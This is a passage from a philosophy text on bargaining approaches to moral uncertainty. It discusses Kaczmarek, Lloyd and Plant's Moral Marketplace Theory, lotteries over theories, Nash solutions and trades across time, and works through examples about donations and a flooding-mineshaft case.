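Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, avoid this result by choosing a different disagreement point. Their Moral Marketplace Theory assigns each moral theory a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. Without a bargain, each share is spent as its theory recommends. A bargain can replace this split only with an allocation that every theory ranks higher. For example, Jane has equal credence in a theory that favors funding fertility treatment and one that favors funding contraception. The two halves of her budget would cancel out, so the bargain gives everything to malaria prevention, which both theories rate as worthwhile.

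If the resources can't be divided, a lottery picks which theory decides, with each theory's chance equal to its credence, which brings back the random dictator point. Suppose two mineshafts are flooding, with 10 giraffes in one and 20 canaries in the other. Peter Singer's view counts the animals equally, while Shelly Kagan's counts a canary for a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 on both views. Blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's, and blocking neither, which saves some of each, is worth 16 and 8 respectively. With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's, so both theories gain by agreeing to block neither. Variance normalization that gives the three options equal probability also chooses to block neither.

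When no deal is possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version that picks the option with the highest probability of winning the lottery. With two options this is a majority vote by credence, the same as narrow normalization, and it can produce the same cycles. They also drop the credences from the exponents, so splitting a theory in two can strengthen its position. If two theories have 10 units of gain to divide, each gets 5. If one of them becomes two identical theories that each enjoy its full gain, the product becomes x²y, so the pair gets a gain of 6.7 and the other theory gets 3.3.

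Plant (2022) argues in *Wheeling and dealing* that theories could trade across time. Someone with 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible might give up meat in return for doing more charity work later. This makes bargaining sensitive to stakes even when each decision has only two options, but the bargain must cover several decisions together.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over them together, but nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that expected choice-worthiness with normalization also has a small-worlds problem.

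Their answer is less arbitrary than picking a grouping, though it implies that two people with the same credences and the same choices should act differently if one of them can plan further ahead. It also still depends on a forecast of future choices. Suppose Jenny must allocate the $1 million today and thinks there is a 10% chance that she will later face the choice about killing. With the worst result on the Pareto frontier as the disagreement point, the Nash solution still funds extinction risk reduction. If the chance is only 1%, the promise not to kill is worth much less under the common-sense theory, and the solution gives the homeless a 40% chance of getting the money.
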